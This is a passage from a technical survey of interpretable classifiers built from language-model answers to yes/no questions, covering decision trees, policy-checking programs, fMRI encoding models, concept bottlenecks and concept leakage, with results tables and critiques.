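A group's impurity is 0 when it contains one class and 0.5 when it contains two classes in equal parts. A question's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size. The program then repeats the search inside each group until the group is nearly pure, has too few examples or has reached the maximum depth.

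One of Grari and colleagues' tasks was to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis using patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In their worked example, the empty question scored 0.495. The first rewrite was about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, and scored 0.470. Some patients with little more than a runny nose still got a yes, so the next wording mentioned only coughing up blood. This scored 0.468, the score a question gets when about 63% of the patients in each group have the same disease. A single question separates the two diseases poorly here, so the nodes below it have to do most of the sorting.

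This is one of the finished trees, with the questions shortened:

```
Coughing up blood, or weight loss?
  yes: Coughing up blood, with fever or intense fatigue?
         yes: TUBERCULOSIS
         no:  Severe pain, with breathlessness or unusual swelling?
                yes: TUBERCULOSIS
                no:  NOT TUBERCULOSIS
  no:  Fever and swollen lymph nodes?
         yes: Itchy or runny nose, or itchy eyes?
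                yes: NOT TUBERCULOSIS
                no:  TUBERCULOSIS
         no:  NOT TUBERCULOSIS
```

A patient who coughs up blood and is extremely tired gets two yeses and a prediction of tuberculosis. Another patient has a fever, a runny nose and no appetite, but no blood, weight loss or swollen lymph nodes. This patient gets two noes and a prediction of no tuberculosis. The question about a runny nose is skipped because it is used only for patients with a fever and swollen lymph nodes. If the judge counted the lost appetite as weight loss, the patient would go down the other side of the tree and get different questions. Every patient in the data without tuberculosis had allergic sinusitis, so the training didn't require the tree to tell tuberculosis from other diseases, such as pneumonia.

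Grari and colleagues compared ACT with direct prompting, with prompts that software had tuned on the same training examples, and with two older methods that use only the words in each text. The older methods are an ordinary decision tree and RuleFit, which learns a weighted set of if–then rules. The table gives accuracy in percent. The columns that involve a language model show averages over four small models.

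| Task | Direct prompt | Best tuned prompt | Tree on words | RuleFit on words | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 65.1 | 78.8 | **80.2** | 72.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 97.0 | **99.0** |
| Jailbreak prompts | 84.5 | 91.4 | 92.8 | **96.8** | 93.4 |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 63.0 | **65.2** |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | **95.2** | 66.8 | 75.2 | 95.1 |

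ACT beat direct prompting on every task. Its margins were widest on the tuberculosis and bank customer tasks, where the labelled examples contain patterns that a language model has not learned. On film reviews it won by one point, because a single question about whether the reviewer liked the film is almost enough to classify a review.

The questions scored at least 20 points higher than the word-based methods on film reviews, which are full of negation and irony. But the ordinary tree scored 6 points higher than ACT on tuberculosis, perhaps because patients describe the disease in much the same words. GPT-4.1 mini, with 82.3%, was the only one of the four judges to do better than the ordinary tree. BERT, an older language model that Grari and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples, reached 90.3%.

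The argument for using ACT on a task like this has to be that people can read it. By contrast, RuleFit's rules test conditions such as whether the score for the word "nasal" is at most 0.238, and some nodes of the word-based spam tree depend on words such as "our" and "any".

Grari and colleagues also had a language model list concepts once, as in the simplest method of the previous section, and fitted an ordinary tree to the answers. ACT did better on all five tasks, by 8 to 37 points. The 37-point gap, on film reviews, is probably due more to the particular list than to the method. Three of the four judges scored between 50% and 56% there, so the list must have lacked a usable question about whether the reviewer liked the film.

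Building a tree one node at a time can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In the escalation task, the agent acted correctly in 74 of the 143 test conversations where escalation was warranted and in 73 of the 143 where it was not. "Was escalation warranted?" therefore leaves the impurity almost unchanged, and a search that scores each question by itself rates it as nearly useless, although it is one of the two questions the correct program needs. The search would have to find a single question that combined both conditions. Someone who has read the policy knows at once that both questions belong in the program.

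### Questions inside code

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, put conditions written in words into database queries. To find the best-selling shirt made in North America from a table that lists countries but not continents, their system Binder writes a query in which a language model answers "North America?" for each country. On a benchmark of questions about tables, Binder got 64.6% right, compared with 61.1% for ordinary queries and 48.7% for the same model answering directly. ViperGPT (2023), which Mazza and Levi cite as a forerunner of their own system, answers questions about images by running Python programs.

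Language models can also write programs that never call a language model when they run. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), coding agents write short classifiers of this kind, which can use, for instance, regular expressions (search patterns for text). Such a program always gives the same result for the same text, but it can only respond to what its patterns match.

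Mazza and Levi's SCOPE searches for a program of predicates, extractors and Python code that gives the same verdicts as a written policy. The code combines the answers and selects the text the judge is given for each predicate, so it can apply the same question to a whole conversation, only the last message, or every item in a list. The judge is a cheap model with reasoning switched off, and it returns only a label. It isn't given the policy, so each predicate has to include any definitions and exceptions it depends on.

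One of their examples comes from a fitness app that sends users short coaching messages. An automated critic checks each message against seven rules and either passes it or fails it with reasons. The program has to audit the critic. It returns "Pass" if the critic rightly accepted a good message, "Fail" if the critic rejected a bad one for valid reasons, and "Bug" if the critic made a mistake. Here is a shortened version of a program from the middle of the search, with simpler names:

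```python
def audit(message, verdict, reasons):
    too_long = word_count(message) >= 18
    extra_sentence = has_multiple_sentences(message)
    good_style = judge("Does the message follow all five other rules?", message)

    should_fail = too_long or extra_sentence or not good_style
    if should_fail != (verdict == "Fail"):
        return "Bug"
    if not should_fail:
        return "Bug" if reasons else "Pass"
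    if not reasons:
        return "Bug"

    for reason in reasons:
        if reason.rule == "word count":
            if not too_long:
                return "Bug"
        elif reason.rule == "sentence count":
            if not extra_sentence:
                return "Bug"
        elif not judge("Is this reason valid?", message, reason):
            return "Bug"
    return "Fail"
```

Code checks two of the seven rules, that a message has fewer than 18 words and that it is a single sentence. The judge checks the other five, which require a message to recommend a concrete exercise, avoid judgmental language, avoid turning exercise into a game, be safe, and fit the user's profile. The original question states these rules, and the judge also receives the profile if there is one.

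Suppose the message is "Raise your arms slowly overhead. Lower them back down with control." The critic failed it for having too many sentences, citing as evidence that it "contains three separate statements joined by semicolons". The message has 11 words, so `too_long` is false. It has two sentences, so `extra_sentence` is true and the message should fail, whatever the judge answers about its style. Because the critic's verdict was "Fail", the program then checks the critic's reasons. The only reason cites the sentence count, and `extra_sentence` is true, so the program returns "Fail".

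The correct result is "Bug". The message does break the rule, but it contains no semicolons, so the critic's evidence is false. The program checks the evidence only for the five rules that the judge handles. For the two length rules, it checks only that the message breaks the rule. A person can find this mistake by reading the code, and a better judge would not fix it.

The exact parts can also give wrong answers about language. In the original code, `has_multiple_sentences` returns true if the message contains a semicolon, or a period, exclamation mark or question mark followed by a space and a capital letter. It would therefore count "Follow Dr. Lee's warm-up today" as more than one sentence. The function gives the same answer every time, but it only approximates what the policy means by a sentence.

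### Tracing a mistake to its source

The search begins with a single predicate, which is the whole policy. In each round, SCOPE runs the current program on all the training samples and records every judge call, including the text the judge read and the label it returned. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, then looks for the cause of each wrong verdict. The training data contain only the final verdicts and no correct answers to the individual questions, so the model replays the code with the recorded answers and determines which of them would have had to be different to give the right verdict.

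For example, suppose the critic rightly passes a short, harmless message, but the program returns "Bug". The message breaks neither length rule, so the result would have been "Pass" if the judge had answered yes to the question about style. The model then checks the text the judge was given. If the text was complete, the question is probably badly worded. If the code left out something the judge needed, the code is at fault. If no change in the answers would have given the right verdict, the code implements the policy incorrectly.

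But the trace can't be more specific than the questions. A no to the style question shows that the judge found at least one of five rules broken, but not which one. Another program that Mazza and Levi found for this task has a separate predicate for each rule.

The strong model can reword or split a predicate, add or remove one, or rewrite the code. Its instructions require it to justify each change by a part of the policy, because a change based only on a phrase that happens to occur in a misjudged sample would fit the samples and not the policy. If several rounds bring no improvement, the search returns to the best program so far and tries something substantially different. It stops after eight rounds, or earlier if the program gets 98% of the training samples right.

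### Looking for counterexamples

A program can do well on its training samples and still omit part of the policy if few of the samples depend on that part. After each revision, SCOPE uses two generators, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, to write new samples that the program is likely to get wrong. One reads the whole program and looks for policy clauses that the program omits or combines incorrectly. This generator wrote the message with the made-up semicolons. The other takes one predicate at a time, along with texts that the judge has received for it, and looks for cases where the predicate's wording no longer matches the policy.

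A sample of this second kind comes from the escalation task. A customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The customer then checks the tracking page, reports that someone signed for the parcel three days ago, and asks again. After finding nobody who has the parcel, the customer asks a third time, and the agent still does not escalate.

The policy excludes messages with new information that changes the situation. The predicate had narrowed this exclusion to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs. Under the predicate, all three messages count and the agent should have escalated. The official label is that the agent was right not to escalate, because the second message turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery.

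Many readers may well agree with the predicate, since the customer wanted the same refund all along. SCOPE has no independent way to settle such a case. The strong model labels each new sample by applying the full policy, without seeing the generator's intended label, and the sample enters the training data only if the two labels agree. This catches careless errors, but the same model produces both labels, so if it consistently misreads the policy, the misreading gets through and the program learns it.

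Mazza and Levi ran the search five times with the counterexamples and five times without, using their weakest judge. The counterexamples raised accuracy from 0.783 to 0.839 on auditing the critic, from 0.813 to 0.865 on checking research plans, and from 0.744 to 0.782 on matching dashboard tiles. They made almost no difference on escalation (0.816 without and 0.815 with). Mazza and Levi call the three gains significant, but they used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. Only the gain on research plans would remain significant at the usual 0.05 threshold on the more common two-sided test.

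### How the programs compare with prompts

Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, the company that built both SCOPE and the benchmark. The benchmark has four tasks, and people labelled all of its test samples:

- **Coaching** is the audit of the fitness critic (71 test samples).
- **Escalation** is the customer-service task (286).
- **Plan** is the check on research plans described earlier, where a plan of a few hundred characters sits inside a record of about 45,000 (81).
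- **Tile-match** is the dashboard task described earlier (124). Its score is the number of tiles in both the predicted and the correct set, divided by the number in either.

These are the results with GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of three judges, averaged over three searches:

| Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Better of two tuned prompts | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
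| CheckEval | – | 0.58 | 0.54 | – |
| RLIE | – | 0.58 | 0.73 | – |
| AFlow | 0.83 | **0.86** | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SCOPE | **0.85** | 0.82 | **0.87** | **0.78** |

CheckEval turns the policy into a checklist and uses the share of yes answers as the score. RLIE, described in the previous section, weighs rules with a regression. Both add up answers, and on Escalation both were only slightly better than chance, as expected from the inequalities at the start of this section. With a much stronger judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, RLIE reached 0.92 on the same task. A strong judge can apply a rule that contains the whole comparison, in which case the way answers are combined matters little.

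AFlow is the closest competitor. It also searches over programs that call a language model, but the calls can have any instructions and don't have to correspond to parts of the policy. It beat SCOPE on Escalation with two of the three judges. Its instructions could also make the judge reason before answering, which the other methods did not allow. Without the counterexamples, SCOPE would also have been behind AFlow on Coaching, and each method would have won two tasks. SCOPE's advantage over the tuned prompts is more secure because it led on all four tasks even without the extra samples.

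Mazza and Levi then ran the programs they had found with GPT-5.4 nano on five open-weight models without further changes. They compared the results with those of two large reasoning models from the first half of 2026, which received the whole policy in one prompt. The table shows the two best open-weight models.

| Model | Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
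| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | program | 0.78 | **0.91** | 0.86 | **0.89** |
| Qwen3-235B | program | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | **0.89** | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole policy | **0.96** | 0.78 | **0.89** | 0.83 |

The four have similar averages, between 0.85 and 0.89. The other three open-weight models averaged between 0.72 and 0.82, so a program does not make every cheap model as good as an expensive one. The programs also had an advantage unrelated to splitting up the task, because the search fitted them to labelled samples while the reasoning models received only the policy. Qwen3-235B did slightly better on Plan when it received the whole policy (0.90) than when it ran the program.

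The programs have clearer advantages in cost and stability. Mazza and Levi estimate that a program on a cheap model costs 9 to 47 times less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it makes several judge calls for each sample. This estimate excludes the search, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 throughout but needs to run only once. In the stability test described earlier, the programs changed far fewer of their outputs than the reasoning models did. Mazza and Levi ran that test only on Tile-match, which they chose because each sample requires several separate decisions, making stable results especially hard to achieve.

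A program's advantage over a tuned prompt shrinks as the judge improves. Replacing the weakest judge with the strongest raised accuracy by an average of 0.26 for tuned prompts and 0.09 for SCOPE. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best tuned prompt matched SCOPE on Coaching (0.93) and Tile-match (0.89) and was within 0.04 of it on Plan. On Coaching, the search that started with the whole policy as one predicate ended with a single, better-worded predicate, and accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93. However, a single predicate gives no intermediate answers to show which rule a message broke.

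## How close do short lists of questions come to the black-box models they replace?

BC-LLM performed about as well as an image network, and SCOPE's programs, run on the best cheap models, nearly matched large reasoning models, but both comparisons used small test sets. Neuroscientists have made a more thorough comparison, testing how well a list of questions predicts a person's brain responses to a story compared with a language model's embeddings.

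The responses come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. An *encoding model* predicts the signal in each voxel from the words the person has just heard. Embeddings work well as inputs, but they make the model a *black box*, because nobody can tell from its weights what a voxel responds to. If the inputs were answers to questions instead, a large weight on "Does the input mention a specific location?" would show that the voxel responds to mentions of specific locations.

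### Predicting brain responses to stories

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, built an encoding model of this kind, QA-Emb. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes/no questions for it, in reply to prompts that asked for ideas from neuroscience, for example, or for summaries of passages from the stories. Two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered every question about every run of ten words, and the program averaged their answers. The predicted signal in voxel $v$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum:

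$$\hat r_v(t) = \sum_k \sum_d w_{v,k,d}\;\phi_k(x_{t-d})$$

Here $\phi_k(x_{t-d})$ is the answer to question $k$ about the words heard $d$ steps earlier. The model includes these delays because blood flow follows brain activity by several seconds. The weights come from *ridge regression*, which penalizes their squares, as the second penalty term in RLIE's elastic net does.

Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner, and Benara and colleagues set aside two of the stories for testing. They compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 components (patterns of activity across the brain), predicted the components, and converted the predictions back into voxel signals. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, averaged over voxels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

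QA-Emb's correlation averaged 0.116. That was 26% better than Eng1000, an established readable model whose 985 features record how often words occur near other words. It was also 5% better than BERT, but 7% (a little under 0.01) worse than the best of several LLaMA models. All these correlations are low, partly because the signal is noisy and the average includes parts of the brain that may have little to do with language.

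The short version of the list is less well tested. For one of the three people, Benara and colleagues used the elastic net to cut the 674 questions to 29. The 29 questions scored 0.122, against 0.118 for all of Eng1000. In a related comparison, the full list scored 0.136 for the same person, so shortening it lowered the score by about a tenth.

Benara and colleagues also checked whether models of this size answer questions correctly, using 54 labelled datasets. Accuracy was fairly high on average but near chance on "Is the input about math research?" The negative examples for that question came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them. The story inputs are easier to judge because each is only ten words long.

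Answering 674 questions about each run of words takes a lot of computation, so Benara and colleagues trained a small network, RoBERTa, to give all the answers at once. On new stories it agreed with the original judge on 88.5% of answers, though this figure is hard to assess without knowing how often the answer was no. The brain predictions were almost as accurate, with an average correlation of 0.111 using the small network's hard (yes-or-no) answers and 0.113 using its soft (graded) ones, compared with 0.114 for the original. Each prediction draws on many questions and many runs of words, so individual errors partly cancel out.

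### Do 35 questions beat LLaMA?

A year later, much the same group reported a stronger result in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025). They started with 606 questions, each standing for a theory about what some part of the brain responds to, and kept the 35 that a regression selected most consistently. The resulting model, QA-35, had an average correlation of 0.097 for the original three people, which is 13.9% better than Eng1000. They then added five people whose scans were not used to choose the questions. Across all eight people, QA-35 was 12.0% better than a model built on LLaMA's embeddings, and 43% better when both models were fitted to only five stories per person, about 75 minutes of listening.

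The weights also fit earlier findings about the brain. The question about locations has large weights in three regions that neuroscientists already associated with places. For 27 of the 35 questions, Singh and colleagues found a roughly matching keyword in Neurosynth, a database that pools results from published fMRI papers. The weight maps for 26 of those 27 questions correlated positively with the published maps. The average correlation was only 0.17, though many keywords matched their questions poorly. For example, the keyword "time" also covers experiments on the timing of actions.

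In a new experiment, one of the original participants listened to two hours of artificial stories in which each paragraph emphasized one question. In the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best, the responses had an average correlation of 0.43 with the weights, although only 8 of the 35 questions were individually significant.

In *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, Samuel Nastase (2026) called the work solid but disputed that QA-35 beat LLaMA. The average hides large differences between people. LLaMA clearly did better for one of the original three, and QA-35 did better for the other two. For one of those two, the advantage disappeared when the models predicted all the voxels instead of just the 100 components. Nastase suspects that compressing the voxels into components favors models with few inputs, because it removes some of the variation in the signal that a richer model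 could have predicted.

The language models also received only ten words of context, to match what the judges saw. Nastase does not expect longer context to help them much, but objects to calling the comparison fair when the models are handicapped. The test recordings may also bias the comparison, because they average brain responses over several hearings of the same story. Averaging reduces noise, but it may also remove responses that occur only when a story is new.

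A more serious problem with the five-story result is that Singh and colleagues chose the 35 questions using the full 20 hours of scans from each of three people. The model fitted to 75 minutes of data therefore benefited from 60 hours of scanning, but LLaMA's embeddings did not. As a control, Nastase proposed applying the same selection procedure to the embeddings, keeping 35 dimensions, and comparing again. If the embeddings then did as well as the questions, the advantage would come from having few inputs rather than from the wording. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) makes this more plausible, since its central finding is that relatively few directions in the embeddings account for the match with the brain. The percentage is also misleading by itself because both correlations are small, between about 0.015 and 0.025 by Nastase's reading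 of the graph.

QA-35 does worse on electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on the brain and follows its activity much more quickly than fMRI. Singh and colleagues used recordings from nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. The answers combined with measurements of the sound roughly matched GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to Nastase, the questions alone were among the weakest models tested, and adding the same sound measurements to LLaMA's embeddings instead would probably give a much better model.

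Singh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a revised version. Microsoft's project page repeats the claim that 35 questions outperform black-box models on both kinds of recording, but the paper's results section describes the questions and the models as roughly equal on ECoG.

A test by another group also counts against the claim. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models rate each content word of a story, in context, on 65 properties such as color, movement and pleasantness. Across the whole brain, these ratings predicted the fMRI signal about as well as the answers to the 35 questions did. Contextual embeddings from LLaMA-2 7B predicted the signal better than the ratings did, and so probably better than the questions too.

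Kolling and colleagues trained on only nine stories, or 1.5 to 2.25 hours of listening. With so little data, the questions should have had a clear advantage if the 43% result held generally. But the two tests also differ in other ways, including the voxels counted, so Kolling's result doesn't directly refute the earlier one. Nastase would accept a more modest claim, that the 35 questions predict fMRI responses about as well as LLaMA's embeddings and are easier to interpret. The evidence roughly supports this claim, though LLaMA's embeddings may predict somewhat better.

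### Fidelity and accuracy

In the brain studies, LLaMA is a rival, and the recorded signal decides which model is better. In *distillation*, a simpler model (the student) learns from a trained network (the teacher), and there are two ways to score it. If $f$ is the student, $T$ the teacher and $y$ the correct answer,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[f(x) = T(x)]$$

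Suppose that the teacher misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients, and the student misdiagnoses 20 different ones. Both have an accuracy of 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses, they agree on just 60 patients, so the fidelity is 60%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student works like its teacher. The converse is safer, because the two accuracies can differ only through inputs on which the models disagree:

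$$|\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(T)| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

Which score matters depends on what the student is for. A bank that wants to replace its credit model needs accuracy, while a regulator who wants to know why the existing model turned people down needs fidelity. A student that corrects the model's mistakes misleads the regulator about those decisions.

### Adding concepts where the student fails

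Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, use the teacher to decide which concepts a bottleneck needs. They start with a network that turns each patch of an image, or each token of a text, into an embedding. The teacher is a small black-box classifier on top of these embeddings. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that HypotheSAEs uses to find questions, supplies thousands of candidate features. The student begins with one of them and adds others in rounds:

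1. A regression predicts the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far. The part it cannot predict is the residual $R$.
2. The program takes the inputs with the largest residuals and finds the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the student.
3. Features that are active in those patches become candidates. The program adds the one that best matches the residual, which is the feature $j$ with the highest $\lVert c_j^\top R\rVert / \lVert c_j\rVert$, where $c_j$ lists the feature's activation on every input.

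On a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the student recognize chainsaws. The fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls. The rounds end when the student's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or stops improving.

A last round of training makes the classifier work with any number of features, taken in the order of their discovery, so that it can stop early on easy inputs. It needed two features to be 90% sure of a gorilla, but 14 to be 95% sure of a polar bear. These are the full lists, with the gap to the teacher in percentage points:

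| Task | Classes | Features kept | Accuracy minus teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |
| News topics | 4 | 94 | −0.2 |
| Sentences in medical abstracts | 5 | 100 | 0.0 |

The gaps are small, and on most tasks a person could read through the whole list. The exception is skin lesion classification, which needed 447 features for seven classes and is the task where readers would most want an explanation. On the six image tasks, picking features at random gave longer lists (231 features on average instead of 145) and a larger average gap (2.1 points instead of 0.4).

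The gaps are differences in accuracy, so they do not measure how often student and teacher agree. Stammer and colleagues choose the features to imitate the teacher, but they fit the final classifier to the correct labels. In one experiment, they replaced the teacher for the medical sentences with a language model that had no training on the task and was right 28% of the time. The student reached 44%, so by the inequality above it must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 16% of the sentences, counting each class equally. A regression on all the active features reached 71%, so the features contained the necessary information, but the poor teacher had led the search to choose the wrong ones. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher that relies on a misleading shortcut can likewise pass it on to the student.

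These features are also not conditions written in words. The classifier receives a feature's activation, and an automated agent names the feature only after the selection has ended. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names but did not have them checked. For the text tasks, they tested how well a language model could predict a feature's activation on new documents from its description. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical sentences, so the descriptions miss much of what activates the features.

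### From a network's features to named concepts

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) also begin with a sparse autoencoder on a trained image network, but they treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and do not feed the feature itself into the bottleneck. GPT-4.1 proposes the name after looking at ten images that activate the feature and ten that do not. It then labels up to 1,000 images by whether the named concept is present, using the most strongly activating ones as a reference. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the network's internal values, and a regression predicts the class from the layer's scores. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

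De Santis and colleagues limit the number of concepts behind each decision, not the size of the whole vocabulary. A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight. They count how many concepts, starting with the largest, make up 95% of the total. If the contributions are 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the count is three, because the first three add up to 4.9 out of 5. The table shows accuracy in percent when the average count is five:

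| Task | Black box | Best earlier concept model | Concepts from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 76.7 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

The new method closes more than half of the gap between the earlier models and the black box on birds and skin lesions, and over two thirds on ImageNet. It still scores 3 to 7 points below the black box, a larger gap than the one between Stammer and colleagues' students and their teachers. Putting the concepts into words may explain some of the difference, but the comparison is loose because the underlying networks differ and Stammer and colleagues set no such limit on concepts per decision. The limit also matters because random words can do about as well as real concepts when each decision uses many of them.

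In return, people can inspect and correct individual decisions. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting the score for that concept to zero gave the right diagnosis. However, De Santis and colleagues concede that the step from image to concept score is still a black box, and that nobody has a systematic way to check whether the model has learned the concept each score is named after.

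### Copying the steps of an argument

The concepts in these models all feed directly into the result. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) lets them feed into one another as well. A teacher model, LLaMA-3-70B, lists the yes/no questions that a human annotator would ask about a text and notes which earlier answers each one depends on. For a restaurant review, judgments of the food and the service lead to an overall impression, which leads to the label "positive" or "negative". The method drops questions for which the teacher's answers are close to random, along with links that the data do not support. It then trains a small network for each remaining question on the teacher's answers, so no large language model has to run afterwards.

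When the student makes mistakes, the program identifies which small network to retrain. It first replaces the answers that a network depends on with the teacher's answers and records the error in the final label. Then it replaces the network's own answer too. The further drop in error measures how much that network contributed to the mistakes. SCOPE similarly replays a program to find a bad answer, but here the teacher has labelled every intermediate step. Removing this targeted retraining reduced accuracy more than removing any other single part of the method.

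On eight tasks, the graph was 0.8 to 3.6 points more accurate than a version without links between the concepts, and 1.2 to 6.0 points more accurate than a plain network of the same general kind. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, the graph scored 89.3%, the version without links 86.1% and the plain network 84.0%. The readable model was therefore more accurate than a small black box, but these comparisons do not include the teacher it is meant to replace.

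The graph is also not a true concept bottleneck, because every small network, including the one that predicts the label, takes an embedding of the text as input along with the earlier answers. The label can therefore be right even when all the intermediate answers are wrong, and a person who reads only those answers may miss the real reason for it.

Distillation can also produce written rules. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) fitted a regression that predicts what a customer-service reply should emphasize, approximated it with a small decision tree, and turned the tree's seven paths into written rules for a language model. The tree reproduced 69% of the variation in the regression's predictions on the 60 training examples. With the rules, 29 of 30 replies succeeded, compared with 28 for a basic prompt and 25 for instructions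 taken directly from the regression. The language model that wrote the replies also judged them. The one-reply lead over the basic prompt means little, and an earlier wording of the rules did worse than the basic prompt (18 against 25). But following the regression more closely clearly did not produce better replies here, since the instructions that followed it exactly did worse than the rules that only approximated it.

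### What has been extracted?

Even a list of questions that matched a black box perfectly would still need a language model, itself a black box, to answer the questions. A reader of QA-Emb's short version can see its 29 questions and the weight of each one in every part of the brain. But the answers come from two language models with about 15 billion parameters in total, one of them from the same LLaMA family as the black box that the questions are compared with. The questions restrict what the regression receives from these models, which still process the text.

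Nastase adds that the brain data do not single out these questions as the right description. Let $\phi$ be the list of answers at one moment, $w$ a voxel's weights, and $R$ any rotation of the 35-dimensional space that the answers span. Then

$$(Rw)\cdot(R\phi) = w\cdot\phi$$

The rotated model makes the same predictions with different weights. Each of its inputs is a mixture, such as 0.6 times the answer about locations plus 0.8 times the answer about dialogue. Ridge regression penalizes both versions equally, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. People prefer the original because they can understand it. A map of where the brain responds to "a journey" may therefore be a convenient summary without explaining what the voxels there do. The experiment with artificial stories partly addresses this objection, since the weights predicted responses to paragraphs written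 around a single question. It does not show that the brain itself divides up language in this way.

Nastase also objects to the term "black box", because anyone can inspect every number in a language model and change it to see what happens, which nobody can do with the minds of the people who write questions. That is true, but any reader can check the judge's answer to a question against the passage. If the answer is that the passage mentions a location and it doesn't, the answer is wrong. A number in an embedding can't be wrong in this sense, because nobody has said what it should be.

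The best check on what a list of questions has captured would be to have people answer the questions, without changing the weights. If the predictions held up, the program would no longer depend on a network. For the brain models, the test stories contain about 4,600 runs of ten words, so 35 questions would require about 160,000 answers, or a little over 220 hours of work at five seconds each. The training stories contain about 154,000 runs, which would require 5.4 million answers and some 7,500 hours.

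Kolling and colleagues compared their language models' ratings with people's. They had 921 people rate 323 pairs of a word and a property, both in isolation and in sentences that made the property more or less relevant. Individuals agreed with each other only weakly, but the average of eight people was reliable. The language models' ratings correlated with that average at 75% to 81% of the maximum that the noise in people's ratings allowed. They followed the consensus about as well as the average of three to five people would, though they were about one point too low on the seven-point scale. This suggests that a small panel of people could replace the language models, but Kolling and colleagues did not test this by putting the people's ratings into the brain model.

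People could also relabel De Santis and colleagues' images, since GPT-4.1 originally labelled them by name. They could not replace the features in Stammer and colleagues' bottlenecks in the same way, because the classifier used the features' activations rather than answers to questions such as "Is there a toothed chain?" A person's answers may differ from those activations wherever a feature's name is inexact.

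## Does the model rely on what the words say?

A program's questions can be sensible and its predictions accurate even if the accuracy comes from something the questions do not mention. Anyone can see from the combiner's weights or code how each answer affects the result, but the answers themselves may depend on something other than what the questions ask about. When this leakage occurs, a score's weight does not mean what a reader would think.

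Feng and colleagues' example of the gray breast shows how this happens. Suppose a program has to distinguish a species with a blue breast from one with a white breast. A person would answer 0 to "gray breast" for every bird, so the question would be useless. But a soft judge might give 0.2 to the blue birds and 0 to the white ones. With a weight of 10, the 0.2 adds 2 to the total and multiplies the odds of the blue species by about 7.4. The program can then tell the species apart using only the condition "gray breast", which is false for both.

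### Early evidence of leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that learned concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural ways of preventing this do not fully work. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured how much information a single score can carry. Using Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, they built models that each used only one of the ten concepts. One sign of arthritis is weak evidence of the overall grade, so these models should predict badly. The table gives the models' errors in units of the grade.

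| Training method | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint: scores and prediction learned together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential: scores first, then a prediction from the scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent: scores and prediction learned separately, both from people's labels | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| People's labels used instead of scores | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, which Koh and colleagues had favored, one concept predicted the grade almost as well as ten. For one of the concepts, predicting from the network's score gave an error of 0.44, while predicting from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. Joint training rewards any change to a score that improves the final prediction, so the network had encoded much of the information about the grade in a score named after one sign.

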